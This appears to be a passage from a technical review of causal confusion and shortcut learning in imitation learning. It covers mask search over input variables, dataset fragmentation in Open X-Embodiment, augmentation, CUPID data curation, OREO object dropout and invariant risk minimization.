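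It is hard to confirm that a proposed instrument is valid. Economists often look for one outside the behaviour they study. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the price of fuel as an instrument for the effect of ticket prices on sales, since it changes ticket prices but not the demand for travel. Imitation methods instead use past states, which every recording of a demonstration contains. Whether a past state is a valid instrument depends on how long the noise lasts. Shao and colleagues say that this generally cannot be verified from data, although independence tests provide indirect evidence.

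The assumption of additive noise also rules out some of the proposed uses. Swamy and colleagues list intensive care among their examples, with a patient's other illnesses as the hidden variable. Shao and colleagues make the same assumption and consider their method unsuitable for much of healthcare, because confounding there is typically non-linear.

A learner that can question the expert doesn't need an instrumental variable. If it asks the pilot what to do at a given position, the pilot reports the intended heading, without the wind's effect.

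## Finding the true causes by intervention

Questioning an expert or testing the policy in trial runs can also settle which inputs the policy should use. De Haan and colleagues' 2019 remedy for causal confusion uses these two kinds of experiment to find out which observed variables the expert responds to.

### One network for every candidate graph

Suppose the observation consists of n separate variables. Each variable may or may not have an arrow to the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. A row G of n zeros and ones represents each graph, with a 1 for every variable that has an arrow. G also works as a mask, because multiplying each variable by its digit sets those without an arrow to zero.

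Training a separate policy for each graph is impractical. Hopper has 14 variables in these tests, and so 16,384 graphs, while Pong has 30 and more than a billion. De Haan and colleagues train a single network f instead. They draw masks at random during training, with each digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, and adjust the network to minimise the average of

ℓ( f(X ⊙ G, G), A ).

Here X ⊙ G is the masked observation, A is the expert's action, and ℓ is the prediction error. The network receives G as a separate input because a zero could otherwise mean either that the brake lamp is off or that the mask hides it.

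After training, each choice of G gives a policy, π_G. A mask that keeps the lamp and hides the pedestrian gives a policy that copies the lamp, and the opposite mask gives one that brakes for pedestrians. Fit to the recordings is not a reliable basis for choosing between them, since the lamp-copying policy may well fit better.

### Scoring masks by running policies

One way to choose is to let π_G act for an episode and record its total return, R_G. The search does not need to know which step earned what. To avoid running all 2ⁿ policies, de Haan and colleagues assume that the return is roughly a constant plus a fixed contribution from each variable that the mask keeps:

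R_G ≈ b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + ... + wₙGₙ.

This is their linear energy model. It has n + 1 unknowns, so a few runs can provide information about untried masks. Suppose a car has three inputs and four trial runs give these invented returns.

| Pedestrian | Lamp | Radio display | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | kept | 55 |
| kept | kept | hidden | 60 |
| hidden | kept | hidden | 10 |
| hidden | hidden | kept | 35 |

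Hiding the radio display raised the return from 55 to 60, so the display's weight is −5. Hiding the pedestrian as well lowered the return from 60 to 10, so the pedestrian's weight is +50. The last run gives b = 40, which makes the lamp's weight −30. The model predicts a return of 90 for the mask that keeps only the pedestrian, although none of the four runs used that mask.

Real returns are noisy, so the search alternates between running policies and refitting the weights.

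1. All weights start at zero, and the first mask keeps each variable with probability one half.
2. The policy for that mask runs for one episode.
3. Linear regression on all the runs so far gives new weights.
4. The next mask keeps variable i with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ)), and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. The final mask keeps the variables with positive weights.

The constant τ controls how much the search explores. With τ = 20 and the weights above, the next mask would keep the pedestrian with probability 0.92, the radio display with probability 0.44 and the lamp with probability 0.18.

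Adding up separate contributions can mislead when variables are useful only together. Suppose a robot arm reaching for a cup gets a return of 60 when its policy receives the positions of both its hand and the cup, 20 with only the cup's position, 0 with only the hand's and 50 with neither. If each mask is used in the same number of runs, the fitted model has a weight of −5 for the hand and +15 for the cup, so the search would favour hiding the hand and keeping the cup, which gives a return of 20. The search may still correct this, because later masks usually keep the cup, and in those runs keeping the hand as well raises the return.

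### Asking the expert where the policies disagree

The other search uses an expert's answers instead of returns. It first runs a mixture of the policies to collect situations. For each situation, it measures how far the individual policies' action probabilities are from the mixture's, on average, and it asks the expert what to do in the situations with the most disagreement. It then scores each mask by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers, and fits the same linear model to the scores.

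In the car example, the policies disagree most when a pedestrian is in the road and the lamp is dark. Such moments are rare in the recordings because the expert is usually braking already. A few expert answers about them are enough to distinguish the policy that copies the lamp from the one that responds to pedestrians.

This explains why the method can need fewer expert answers than DAgger. DAgger trains on the expert's labels, so it needs enough of them to learn the right actions, while this method uses the answers only to choose among policies the network already contains. But the chosen policy has trained only on the original demonstrations, so it has no new examples of recovering from mistakes.

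### Results on the five tasks

On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes of searching by trial runs brought the return close to that of a policy trained without the previous action. De Haan and colleagues found that the final masks kept the true causes and hid the planted correlate. Adversarial imitation needed far more episodes to do as well on Hopper. Using the mask-trained network with nothing hidden, which amounts to ordinary dropout, helped on both tasks, but clearly less than the search did.

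Querying the expert also identified the right variables on both tasks, though it closed only part of the gap in returns. With the same number of queries, DAgger earned lower returns. It needed hundreds of queries to reach similar returns on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first had to turn each image into separate variables. They used a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it, with a training penalty that encourages each number to represent a different property. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The compression itself reduced performance somewhat. On Pong and UpNDown, the policy found through trial runs matched one trained on compressed images without the planted digit. On Enduro, it outperformed ordinary cloning.

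They also checked what the Pong mask hid by randomly changing the hidden numbers and reconstructing the image. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the digit changed or became unreadable. Changing the numbers hidden by a random mask of the same size disturbed the ball and paddles.

Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. A policy can agree with the expert almost everywhere in Pong and still lose if it errs in the few moments when the ball reaches the paddle.

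### When a mask cannot separate the features

The method can hide the lamp only if some variable represents the lamp and nothing else. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, where the input is the car's position, its velocity and the previous action. They applied a fixed random rotation to these three numbers, so each new number was a mixture of all three. The rotation loses no information, but no mask can hide only the previous action.

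| Search | Return with separate features | Return with mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trial runs | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

MountainCar subtracts one point per step, so mixing the features made the car take about 8 more steps with trial runs and 25 more with expert queries. De Haan and colleagues give no spread for these averages, so the smaller difference could be partly noise. The test is also mild, because three mixed numbers are far simpler than the features inside an image network.

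### Why passive causal discovery did not apply

Some algorithms try to recover a causal graph from recordings alone. The widely used PC algorithm does this by testing which variables are independent given others. In the 2019 graph, an observed variable should have an arrow to the expert's action if and only if it still helps predict that action given the previous observation and action.

The test fails when the past determines the present. Suppose a pedestrian walks at a constant speed, so earlier frames determine exactly where the pedestrian is now. The current position then adds no information beyond those frames, and the algorithm removes the arrow from pedestrian to braking, even though the driver is braking for the pedestrian. This is the failure of faithfulness described earlier for MountainCar. If pedestrians sometimes stopped without warning, the driver's response would reveal the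 arrow.

De Haan and colleagues also trained a version of the network that favoured masks consistent with the demonstrations, and started the search from those masks. This sped up the early episodes on MountainCar but made little difference on Hopper. This version was also hard to train with many variables, so they left it out of the Atari tests.

### Choosing only the starting state

In the method of Pfrommer and colleagues, engineers intervene once per demonstration by choosing the physical state in which it starts. The method needs neither a return signal nor an expert who answers questions. In CartPole, where a cart moves sideways to balance a pole, the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The engineers draw the starting values from a distribution that covers every possible state, and the expert performs the task from there. A β-VAE turns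 the images into separate features.

The algorithm then looks for a state variable whose starting value is statistically dependent on both the feature in the first frame and at least one expert action within the next H steps. If it finds one, it keeps the feature, because the feature might influence the expert. If no state variable passes both tests, it masks the feature in every frame. It measures dependence with Hoeffding's D, a statistic between −0.5 and 1 that is above zero for dependent variables. Each demonstration supplies one pair of values, and the threshold for D is set slightly above zero to allow for imperfect features.

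In a simulated car, the engineers might place a pedestrian at a random distance. The distance affects both the pedestrian's image and the driver's braking, so the algorithm keeps the image as a feature. It masks the lamp if the lamp's first value is unrelated to the chosen state. The test has to use the first step because later variables all share past causes. It also matters that the engineers choose the state, because the lamp and the pedestrian might be linked under ordinary starting conditions, for example if recordings often begin just after a driver has braked at a crossing.

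Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the masking is *conservative*, meaning that with unlimited demonstrations it almost surely never hides a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes some smoothness conditions and that the expert follows the same rule at every step, reacts within H steps and uses only features that depend on the physical state. It does not rule out keeping a feature that the expert ignores. For example, a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window depends on the pedestrian's position, which affects braking, so the masking would keep the reflection even if the driver never looked at it.

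The experiments used CartPole and Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that moves its tip to a target. The researchers encoded the previous action in the images as the colour of a square in CartPole and the position of a red dot in Reacher. They chose the first colour or position at random, which guaranteed the independence that the test is meant to detect. With 1,000 expert demonstrations for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher, the masked policies did much better than ordinary cloning. On CartPole, the masked policy performed nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. A gap remained on Reacher, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to imperfect separation of the features.

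### Camera images and physical robots

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the trial-run search to ordinary image features, without first trying to separate them. A simulated two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other. The demonstrations included six other cubes with fixed colours and positions, which were removed for the main test. The table gives success rates in that test, averaged over three training runs.

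| Policy | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning with action chunks | 23% |
| Mask-trained network, nothing hidden | 2% |
| Mask-trained network, random mask | 48% |
| Mask-trained network, mask from the search | 82% |
| Ordinary cloning on demonstrations with one to six varied cubes | 91% |

The random mask accounts for a good part of the gain, and the search adds 34 points. But the mask covers 153,600 features and the search used only 50 trial runs, far too few to determine each feature's weight. The search may have found a mask that works without identifying any causes. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the trial runs included the extra cubes. If the runs did not include them, the search selected its mask under the test conditions. This is also not a clear case of causal confusion, because cubes that never change cannot correlate with the expert's actions. Ordinary distribution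 shift could explain the original failure.

Chen and colleagues argue that separate features are unnecessary, because the true causes determine the action in the same way even if they influence one another. This is compatible with the MountainCar result. Even if the action is a well-defined function of the true causes, a mask cannot isolate those causes if each feature mixes them with something else.

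Researchers working on physical robots more often intervene on the policy's input to find out what the *policy* relies on. In *ActGaze*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a vision-language-action model, a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction. They hid whole camera views or blurred small image regions and measured how much worse the policy predicted the demonstrated actions. They trained a second network to predict which regions mattered, then trained the policy further to shift its attention towards them. On four tasks that require precision, such as inserting a straw and plugging in a connector, the average success rate rose from 77.0 to 91.5 percent.

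This improves a policy that already depends mostly on the right regions. But if a driving policy brakes because its brake lamp is lit, blurring the lamp would damage the predictions most, so the procedure would direct even more attention to the lamp. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the image into the robot, the relevant objects and the rest, then measuring how much of the policy's sensitivity falls on the rest. This division requires knowledge of the task. *CofactVLA* (2026) instead hides the instruction to estimate what the policy would do from its images alone, and compares this with what it does when given the instruction to reduce visual shortcuts.

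### What the search requires

Separable features are the hardest requirement to meet outside a simulator. Even when the features are perfectly separated, the 2019 method keeps or hides each variable for the whole task. But according to *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), which visual details matter in manipulation depends on both the task and the current state. For example, a cup's handle may be irrelevant while the arm crosses the table but essential when the gripper closes.

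Trial runs also have to be safe. The search runs policies with randomly hidden inputs, and it would be unacceptable to test a car on a public road when its policy cannot see pedestrians. *It's Not Just More Demos* similarly notes that using DAgger on robot hardware can be slow, expensive and dangerous, because it runs a flawed policy to collect an expert's corrections. The paper instead checks whether the policy's action changes between pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in details irrelevant to the task. Choosing the state in which each demonstration starts also avoids running flawed policies, but covering every possible state would include starting a demonstration with a pedestrian directly in front of a moving car.

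Using the return signal requires some access to the goal, which engineers who clone a demonstrator may lack. But it requires only one total per episode, which a person could supply by scoring whole drives without having to define good driving.

Trial runs are also limited because they expose only the correlations that break during the runs. In the windy mazes of Tagor and colleagues, policies that used the misleading compass did about as well as the others until the wind changed. Hiding the compass would therefore have made little difference to total return under the original wind, so a search based on that return would have had little basis for hiding it.

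## Scene cues in robot manipulation and changes to the training data

Engineers who cannot run risky trials or question an expert can still change the recordings before training. In robot manipulation, this often means breaking a link between a task and the place where people recorded it. Suppose one laboratory films an arm opening drawers, always from the left, and another films an arm stacking cups, always from the right. The camera position then predicts the task as accurately as the instruction does. A policy trained on both sets can ignore the instruction and still do well, as long as each task keeps its camera position. A wall colour, a tablecloth or an unrelated object on the table can predict the task in the same way.

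Unlike the brake lamp, these cues do not depend on the policy's own actions. As with the compass in the windy mazes, the policy fails only when the setting changes, in this case when someone asks for one laboratory's task in the other's setting.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this failure in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million robot recordings pooled from many projects. In a simulator, they instructed three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently tried instead to pick up a coke can, a task found only in another part.

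Xing and colleagues reproduced the problem on a small scale with π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. A tissue bag and a snack bag lay in front of a robot arm. The left camera recorded all 20 demonstrations of putting the tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera recorded all 20 with the snack bag. After they trained π0 further on these recordings and swapped the cameras, the model succeeded in only 20 percent of trials. Raters gave each attempt a "shortcut" score of 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average score was 0.6.

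### Measuring diversity and fragmentation

Xing and colleagues blame two properties of pooled datasets. Each sub-dataset has little diversity, and the sub-datasets have little in common, which they call fragmentation. To measure both, they convert the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, using pretrained vision networks, and scale each list to length one. If x and y are the lists for two recordings from the same sub-dataset, then

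diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t × (distance between x and y)²),

where t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With t = 20, diversity is 1 if all the images are identical, about 2.2 if every pair is 0.2 apart, and about 148 if every pair is 0.5 apart. Disparity uses the same formula with x and y from *different* sub-datasets. Fragmentation is high when disparity is large relative to diversity, so that each sub-dataset is a tight cluster far from the others.

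They applied these measures to 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment. All of the sub-datasets, including DROID, whose creators had set out to make it diverse, were much less diverse than common image datasets. Most had fewer than ten tasks. Only 165 of the collection's 182,158 distinct task instructions occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

A short calculation shows how this structure creates a spurious feature. Suppose two laboratories each supply half of the recordings and share no tasks and no camera positions, and that each laboratory chooses the camera independently of the task. Xing and colleagues prove that the normalised mutual information between task and camera, which is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 if each determines the other, equals

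4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and camera positions within the two laboratories. With one task and one camera position each, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions each, C is 8 and the result is one third.

The camera still provides exactly one bit, though, because it reveals which laboratory made the recording. The normalised figure falls because identifying the task now requires more information. The camera rules out four of the eight tasks, and the policy needs the instruction or the objects to choose among the other four. Diversity therefore encourages the policy to learn to use the instruction, but the camera remains correlated with the task.

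Overlap between sub-datasets can remove the correlation between task and camera position if the proportions are right. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on this correlation that falls to zero when two laboratories cover all the same tasks and camera positions, but the bound cannot hold in general. Suppose both laboratories record two tasks from two cameras. One uses task 1 and camera 1 each 90 percent of the time, and the other uses each 10 percent of the time. Every combination occurs, and each laboratory chooses the camera independently of the task, but in the pooled data the camera's number matches the task's 82 percent of the time.

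Xing and colleagues also suggest why policies favour the image when the image and the instruction predict the task equally well. In a linear model with zero initial weights, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its input varies with the target. Doubling the numerical gap between two groups' values doubles that change. In Open X-Embodiment, the images from different sub-datasets are far apart, while the instructions are close together because many tasks involve similar picking and placing. Xing and colleagues analyse only the linear case and offer the extension to large networks as a hypothesis.

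### When more variety helps and when it hurts

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm puts a bowl on a red plate. The ten tasks differed in the bowl's starting position and the instruction. They divided the tasks between two sub-datasets with different ranges of camera angles, then tested each task from the other sub-dataset's angles. The policies were π0, a smaller vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which received no instruction and had to rely on the image.

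Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, let all three policies succeed in some of the swapped tests, where they had previously failed every time. The policies stopped attempting the wrong task before they became able to complete the right one. Widening the ranges while keeping their centres fixed also narrows the gap between them, so the effect of diversity is hard to separate from the effect of the smaller gap. Adding more bowl positions helped the two policies that received instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

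Adding more camera angles made performance worse when the angle depended on the task. Xing and colleagues first used two angles for ten tasks, so the angle alone could not identify the task. They then gave each task its own angle, so that the angle identified the task, and MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests dropped to zero.

Some real sub-datasets have the same fault. In one from a Berkeley laboratory, people moved around behind the robot while the researchers worked through the tasks in turn, so each stretch of recording had its own task and its own background. In another, the scene and the task changed together. A third, Language Table, had occasional lighting changes that were unrelated to the task, which Xing and colleagues consider harmless. Adding more recordings like those in the first two would add variety, but also more scene cues to the task.

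### Evidence from 2026

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested a wider range of vision-language-action models on pairs of tasks. A visual cue matched the instruction throughout training, and the researchers then tested the models with the cue from one task and the instruction from the other. One simulated robot had to move a cube to a mat on the left or right. The background was brown in every left-hand demonstration and white in every right-hand one. A physical robot had to put a cup on the left or right target. The cup was purple for left and green for right, and in a harder version the left-hand demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background.

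The table gives results for π0.5 (a successor to π0), the much smaller SmolVLA, and SmolVLA with an older version of its vision-language network. The last column is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the cue.

| Cue | Policy | Success, trained pairings | Success, crossed pairings | Followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (simulated) | π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
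| Camera angle (simulated) | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Background (simulated) | π0.5 | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| Background (simulated) | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real) | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real) | SmolVLA, older network | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel (real) | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel (real) | SmolVLA, older network | 100% | 0% | 100% |

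The same data can therefore produce very different policies. Model size and general ability did not predict which policies would follow the cue. SmolVLA often followed the camera angle even when Gerigk and colleagues gave it the vision-language network with the best general benchmark scores of those they tested. They also blocked information from the image at different layers of some of the models, and found that the image pushed the internal representation of the action towards the cued task in the early layers. The models differed in how far the instruction corrected this in later layers.

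In simulation, SmolVLA never attempted the cued task but still failed at least 90 percent of the crossed trials, so avoiding the cue is not enough to succeed at the task. The crossed scenes were new to it, and ordinary distribution shift could explain those failures.

These tests had only two tasks each, with a cue that matched the task perfectly. On the physical robot, each figure comes from one trained policy and 40 trials. The results are good evidence that current models can ignore an instruction, but they don't measure how often policies trained on larger and messier datasets do so.

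### Recording the cue independently of the task

The most direct fix is to vary the cue independently of the task when collecting demonstrations. If an engineer picks the camera position at random before each demonstration, the position gives no information about the task. The combinations of cue and task do not need to appear in equal numbers. The cube-passing test in the previous section is consistent with this approach, since ordinary cloning did better after training on varied cubes than the searched mask did without them.

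Recording every combination may also be unnecessary. Xing and colleagues returned to the tissue bag and the snack bag and added "bridge" data, which were demonstrations with a third object recorded from both cameras. With the cameras swapped for the two original bags, success rose from 20 to 75 percent and the average shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0.

The enlarged dataset still had no left-camera examples of the snack bag, so a policy could have fit it by using the instruction for the third object and the camera for everything else. π0 did not learn that rule, perhaps because following the instruction every time was simpler. The bridge worked because of how this network generalises, so it may not work with another network or a stronger cue.

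Varying everything is rarely practical because it means moving cameras and rebuilding scenes. Xing and colleagues recommend holding constant whatever the policy does not need to generalise over and varying the rest systematically. For a policy that will be used in one factory, the camera could stay in the same position for all tasks. Its position would then carry no information about the task, although the policy might still fail if somebody moved the camera later.

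### Editing the recordings

Augmentation creates the missing combinations by editing existing recordings. Let u be everything that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the position of the target object, let v be the cue, and let a be the action. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, define the ideal policy as one for which

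P(a | u, v) = P(a | u).

Replacing v with a new value v′ while keeping the recorded action is safe if the distribution of right actions stays the same, that is, if P(a | u, v′) = P(a | u, v). Changing the tablecloth normally meets this condition. Changing the camera position meets it if the action is recorded as a movement relative to the robot's base, but not if it is recorded as a direction in the camera image, because the same movement has a different direction in the image from each camera position.

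In another test by Xing and colleagues, every banana demonstration had a yellow tablecloth and the left camera, while every watermelon demonstration had a bare table and the right camera. Their program cut the banana out of each image, filled in the background, and pasted a watermelon where the banana's centre had been. It then put the banana back elsewhere as a distraction. The average shortcut score on the real robot fell from 0.8 to about 0.25.

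The pasted watermelon has to be where the banana was, because the recorded gripper still closes there. If the program had put the watermelon 20 centimetres further to the right, training would have taught the policy to grasp at empty table 20 centimetres to the left of a watermelon. The edit would have changed u while keeping an action that was right only for the old u. Even with the centres aligned, a grip that fits a banana may be too narrow for a watermelon. The instruction also has to change with the object, or the policy learns to pick up a watermelon when asked for a banana.

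Edited images must also match the originals in every other respect. If the editing model blurs the gripper or shifts the edge of a cup, the recorded action no longer quite matches the picture. Artefacts can also become spurious features, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Xing and colleagues also tried using a model that redraws a scene from another angle to generate the missing camera view for each bag. Success with the cameras swapped rose from 20 to 55 percent and the shortcut score fell to 0.15, a smaller improvement than with bridge data. One possible reason is that every left-camera image of the snack bag was now synthetic, so the policy could have learned to associate that task with flaws that real camera images don't have.

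Tong and colleagues designed their video editor to limit this damage. An image-editing model changes the background or lighting in one frame, and a second model applies the new appearance to every frame from every camera. The outlines in the original video guide the second model, so objects keep their shapes and movements.

They then varied the amount of edited video and measured how well π0 predicted recorded actions in a cloth-folding task. With real video only, the mean squared error was 0.0021 in the original setting and 0.0700 in visually unfamiliar ones. With equal amounts of real and edited video, the error fell to 0.0010 in unfamiliar settings but rose to 0.0036 in the original setting. With three parts edited video to one part real, the error in unfamiliar settings rose to 0.0242, and with four parts it fell to 0.0015.

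Tong and colleagues think the jump marks the point where the mixed data lose coherence, and they propose a statistic of the image features that predicts it before training. Given the recovery at four parts, a single bad training run could also explain the jump. The rise in error in the original setting is more consistent, since it occurred in every mixture. At five parts to one, that error reached 0.0048, more than double the original figure.

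These are open-loop scores, so the tests on a physical robot matter more. After training on the mixture that the statistic selected, π0's success at picking up a toy in front of a new background rose from 5 to 85 percent, and Diffusion Policy's rose from 0 to 85 percent, over 20 trials per condition. Success in the original setting also rose, from 40 to 70 percent for π0 and from 55 to 70 percent for Diffusion Policy, so removing a cue is probably not the only benefit. The baseline policies were trained on real video alone, so the results support adding edited video but do not show that the choice of ratio made a difference.

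The same idea applies to text, where edited pairs of answers can change length or format while the better answer stays the same.

### Removing the demonstrations that lead to failure

Curation removes or reweights existing demonstrations. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) choose which demonstrations to remove by estimating how each one affects the policy's success when it acts.

Retraining the policy once for each demonstration, with that demonstration left out, would answer this directly but take a great deal of compute. CUPID instead uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of a small change in a training example's weight without retraining.

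1. Behavioural cloning on all the demonstrations produces a policy π.
2. The policy attempts the task, 25 times in the tests on real robots. Each trial run receives a return R of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For each action a′ that the policy took in a situation s′, CUPID estimates how much more likely that action would have become if training had given more weight to a demonstrated pair (s, a).
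4. It adds up these estimates over all the steps of the trial run and the demonstration, multiplies the sum by R, and averages over the trial runs.
5. Engineers remove the demonstrations with the lowest averages and train a new policy.

The estimate in step 3 is

−∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a).

Here ∇ℓ(s, a) is the gradient of the training loss on the demonstrated pair with respect to the network's parameters. The matrix H measures the curvature of the total loss around the trained parameters, so H⁻¹ converts a change in one example's weight into the resulting change in the parameters. Multiplying by ∇log π(a′ | s′) gives the effect on the probability of the action taken.

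Suppose one trial run succeeds and another fails. Giving more weight to demonstration A would raise the total for the successful run's actions by 0.2 and the total for the failed run's actions by 1.0, so A's score is (0.2 − 1.0) / 2 = −0.4. Giving more weight to demonstration B would raise the successful run's total by 0.8 and lower the failed run's total by 0.5, so B's score is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. CUPID would remove A first, even though A is a good demonstration for the situation it was recorded in.

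Agia and colleagues tested this on a robot that takes a book from a shelf. If the book stands alone, the robot can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, the robot has to pull vertically, or the upper book falls. The 120 demonstrations divide as follows.

| Situation | Background | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Another book on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
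| Another book on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

Each type of pull appears in 60 demonstrations, but 75 percent of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull. The original policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44 percent) against that background, and it often pulled horizontally despite a book on top. CUPID removed half of the training demonstrations, including many horizontal pulls with a white background, and the policy trained on the rest succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84 percent).

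The upper book was visible and determined the correct pull in every demonstration, so Spencer and colleagues would presumably attribute the failure to limited data or an unsuitable policy class. Curation still helped because it made the background less predictive of the correct pull. Removing 40 of the 60 horizontal demonstrations, for example, would make the white background appear equally often with each pull.

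Other ways of choosing demonstrations did not help. One trained a classifier to tell states in successful trials from states in failed ones. Agia and colleagues report that the classifier associated the upper book with failure, since the book was there when the robot failed. Removing the demonstrations that contain the book would make the spurious correlation stronger. Another method selected consistent, predictable movements, so it kept the horizontal pulls.

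CUPID's estimates rely on several approximations, and computing them for a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. They also leave out interactions between demonstrations. Engineers still have to decide how many demonstrations to remove, and removing too many makes the policy worse. On one simulated task, where the robot fits a square nut onto a peg, removing almost any demonstration lowered success.

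### What each repair requires

The repairs differ most in what somebody has to know about the cue beforehand.

| Repair | Knowledge of the cue | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Varied collection | Which parts of the scene might stand for the task, before recording starts | A way to vary them independently of the task |
| Edited recordings | Which parts to edit, and that the right action does not depend on them | An editor that leaves everything else intact |
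| CUPID | None | Trial runs in which the cue misleads the policy, a verdict on each run, and demonstrations that contradict the cue |

Agia and colleagues could use CUPID without specifying that the background mattered, but, as with the search over masks, they still had to run the policy in settings where that cue led to wrong actions.

Removing data also cannot add a missing combination of scene cue and task. In the test with the two bags, no demonstration showed the snack bag from the left camera, so no subset of those 40 demonstrations that kept both tasks could have separated the camera from the task. The bookshelf data had 20 demonstrations of a vertical pull against a white background, which CUPID could keep, but none of a horizontal pull against a dark background. The dark background therefore still predicted a vertical pull perfectly after curation. All the trials used a white background,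 so they did not test the effect of this remaining correlation.

Varied collection and editing can supply missing combinations, but only for cues somebody has thought of. Shuffling the order of tasks during recording offers some protection against cues nobody has thought of. If the Berkeley researchers had switched tasks at random after each demonstration, the people moving around behind the robot would have appeared about equally often with every task, even if nobody had noticed them. Shuffling cannot help with a cue that appears in all of a laboratory's recordings, unless that laboratory also records the other tasks.

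## Objects, invariance and human attention as training constraints

Engineers can also leave the recordings unchanged and constrain training to make it harder for the policy to rely on a spurious feature. One such constraint, used in some repairs for the copycat problem, penalises information about the previous action. Other constraints use information that the recorded observations and actions do not contain, such as which parts of an image belong to one object, where each recording comes from, or what the demonstrator was paying attention to.

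### Dropping whole objects

Dropout, a standard training technique, sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. This is a weak defence against a spurious object in an image, because an object usually affects several units. For example, the digit that shows the previous action in an Atari game might cover four cells of the network's feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell summarises one part of the image. If dropout hides each cell with probability one half, it hides the whole digit in only one image in 16.

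*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes a method called OREO, which hides all the cells of an object together.

1. A VQ-VAE, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, trains on the demonstration images. It assigns each cell one of 512 codes, and cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code or similar ones.
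2. For each training image, the procedure switches off each code with probability one half and sets every cell with that code to zero.
3. The policy learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining cells.

The training loss is −log π(a | f(s) ⊙ M), where f(s) is the policy's feature map and M is the mask of zeros and ones. After training, the policy receives the whole image. The mask hides the whole digit in half of the training images if the digit's four cells share a code, but in only one in 16 if each cell has its own code. The method therefore depends on codes that match objects.

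On the 27 Atari games with the digit, cloning's mean score was 73.2 percent of the human score. OREO raised the mean to 105.6 percent, but the median rose only from 44.1 to 51.2 percent. Ordinary dropout reached a mean of 79.0 percent, and dropping random square blocks of the feature map reached 91.7 percent. OREO's mean is well above the 82.0 percent that cloning achieved without the digit, so its benefit must go beyond undoing the harm from the digit. It may also reduce reliance on other correlates, or reduce ordinary overfitting. In CARLA, OREO raised the share of successful trips among moving obstacles from 18 to 30 percent. Ordinary dropout reached 26 percent, and the difference between the two is uncertain because there were four training runs with a spread of about five points.

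OREO scored lower than cloning in two games, Asterix and Breakout. The mask hides causes as often as correlates, and in Breakout it may often have hidden the ball, which the player has to follow. The network can still learn a separate rule for images that show the digit, as with ChauffeurNet's past-motion dropout. The paper acknowledges that OREO does not identify causes. OREO encourages the policy to use every object, and it applies only to images.

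### Features that predict equally well everywhere

If engineers have recordings from several settings, they can look for features whose relation to the expert's action is the same in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training loss. Its opening example is a classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80 percent of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90 percent in another's, the difference suggests that the link between cows and pasture is spurious.

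A similar example shows how this works for a policy. Suppose that half of the patients at each of two hospitals have low oxygen, and that doctors at both hospitals ventilate 80 percent of these patients and 20 percent of the others. The records also contain a billing code, which clerks enter mostly for ventilated patients. The code matches the doctor's decision for 95 percent of patients at hospital A and 85 percent at hospital B.

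| What the policy knows | Probability of ventilation, hospital A | Probability of ventilation, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen is low | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Code is present | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Oxygen is low, code is absent | 0.17 | 0.41 |

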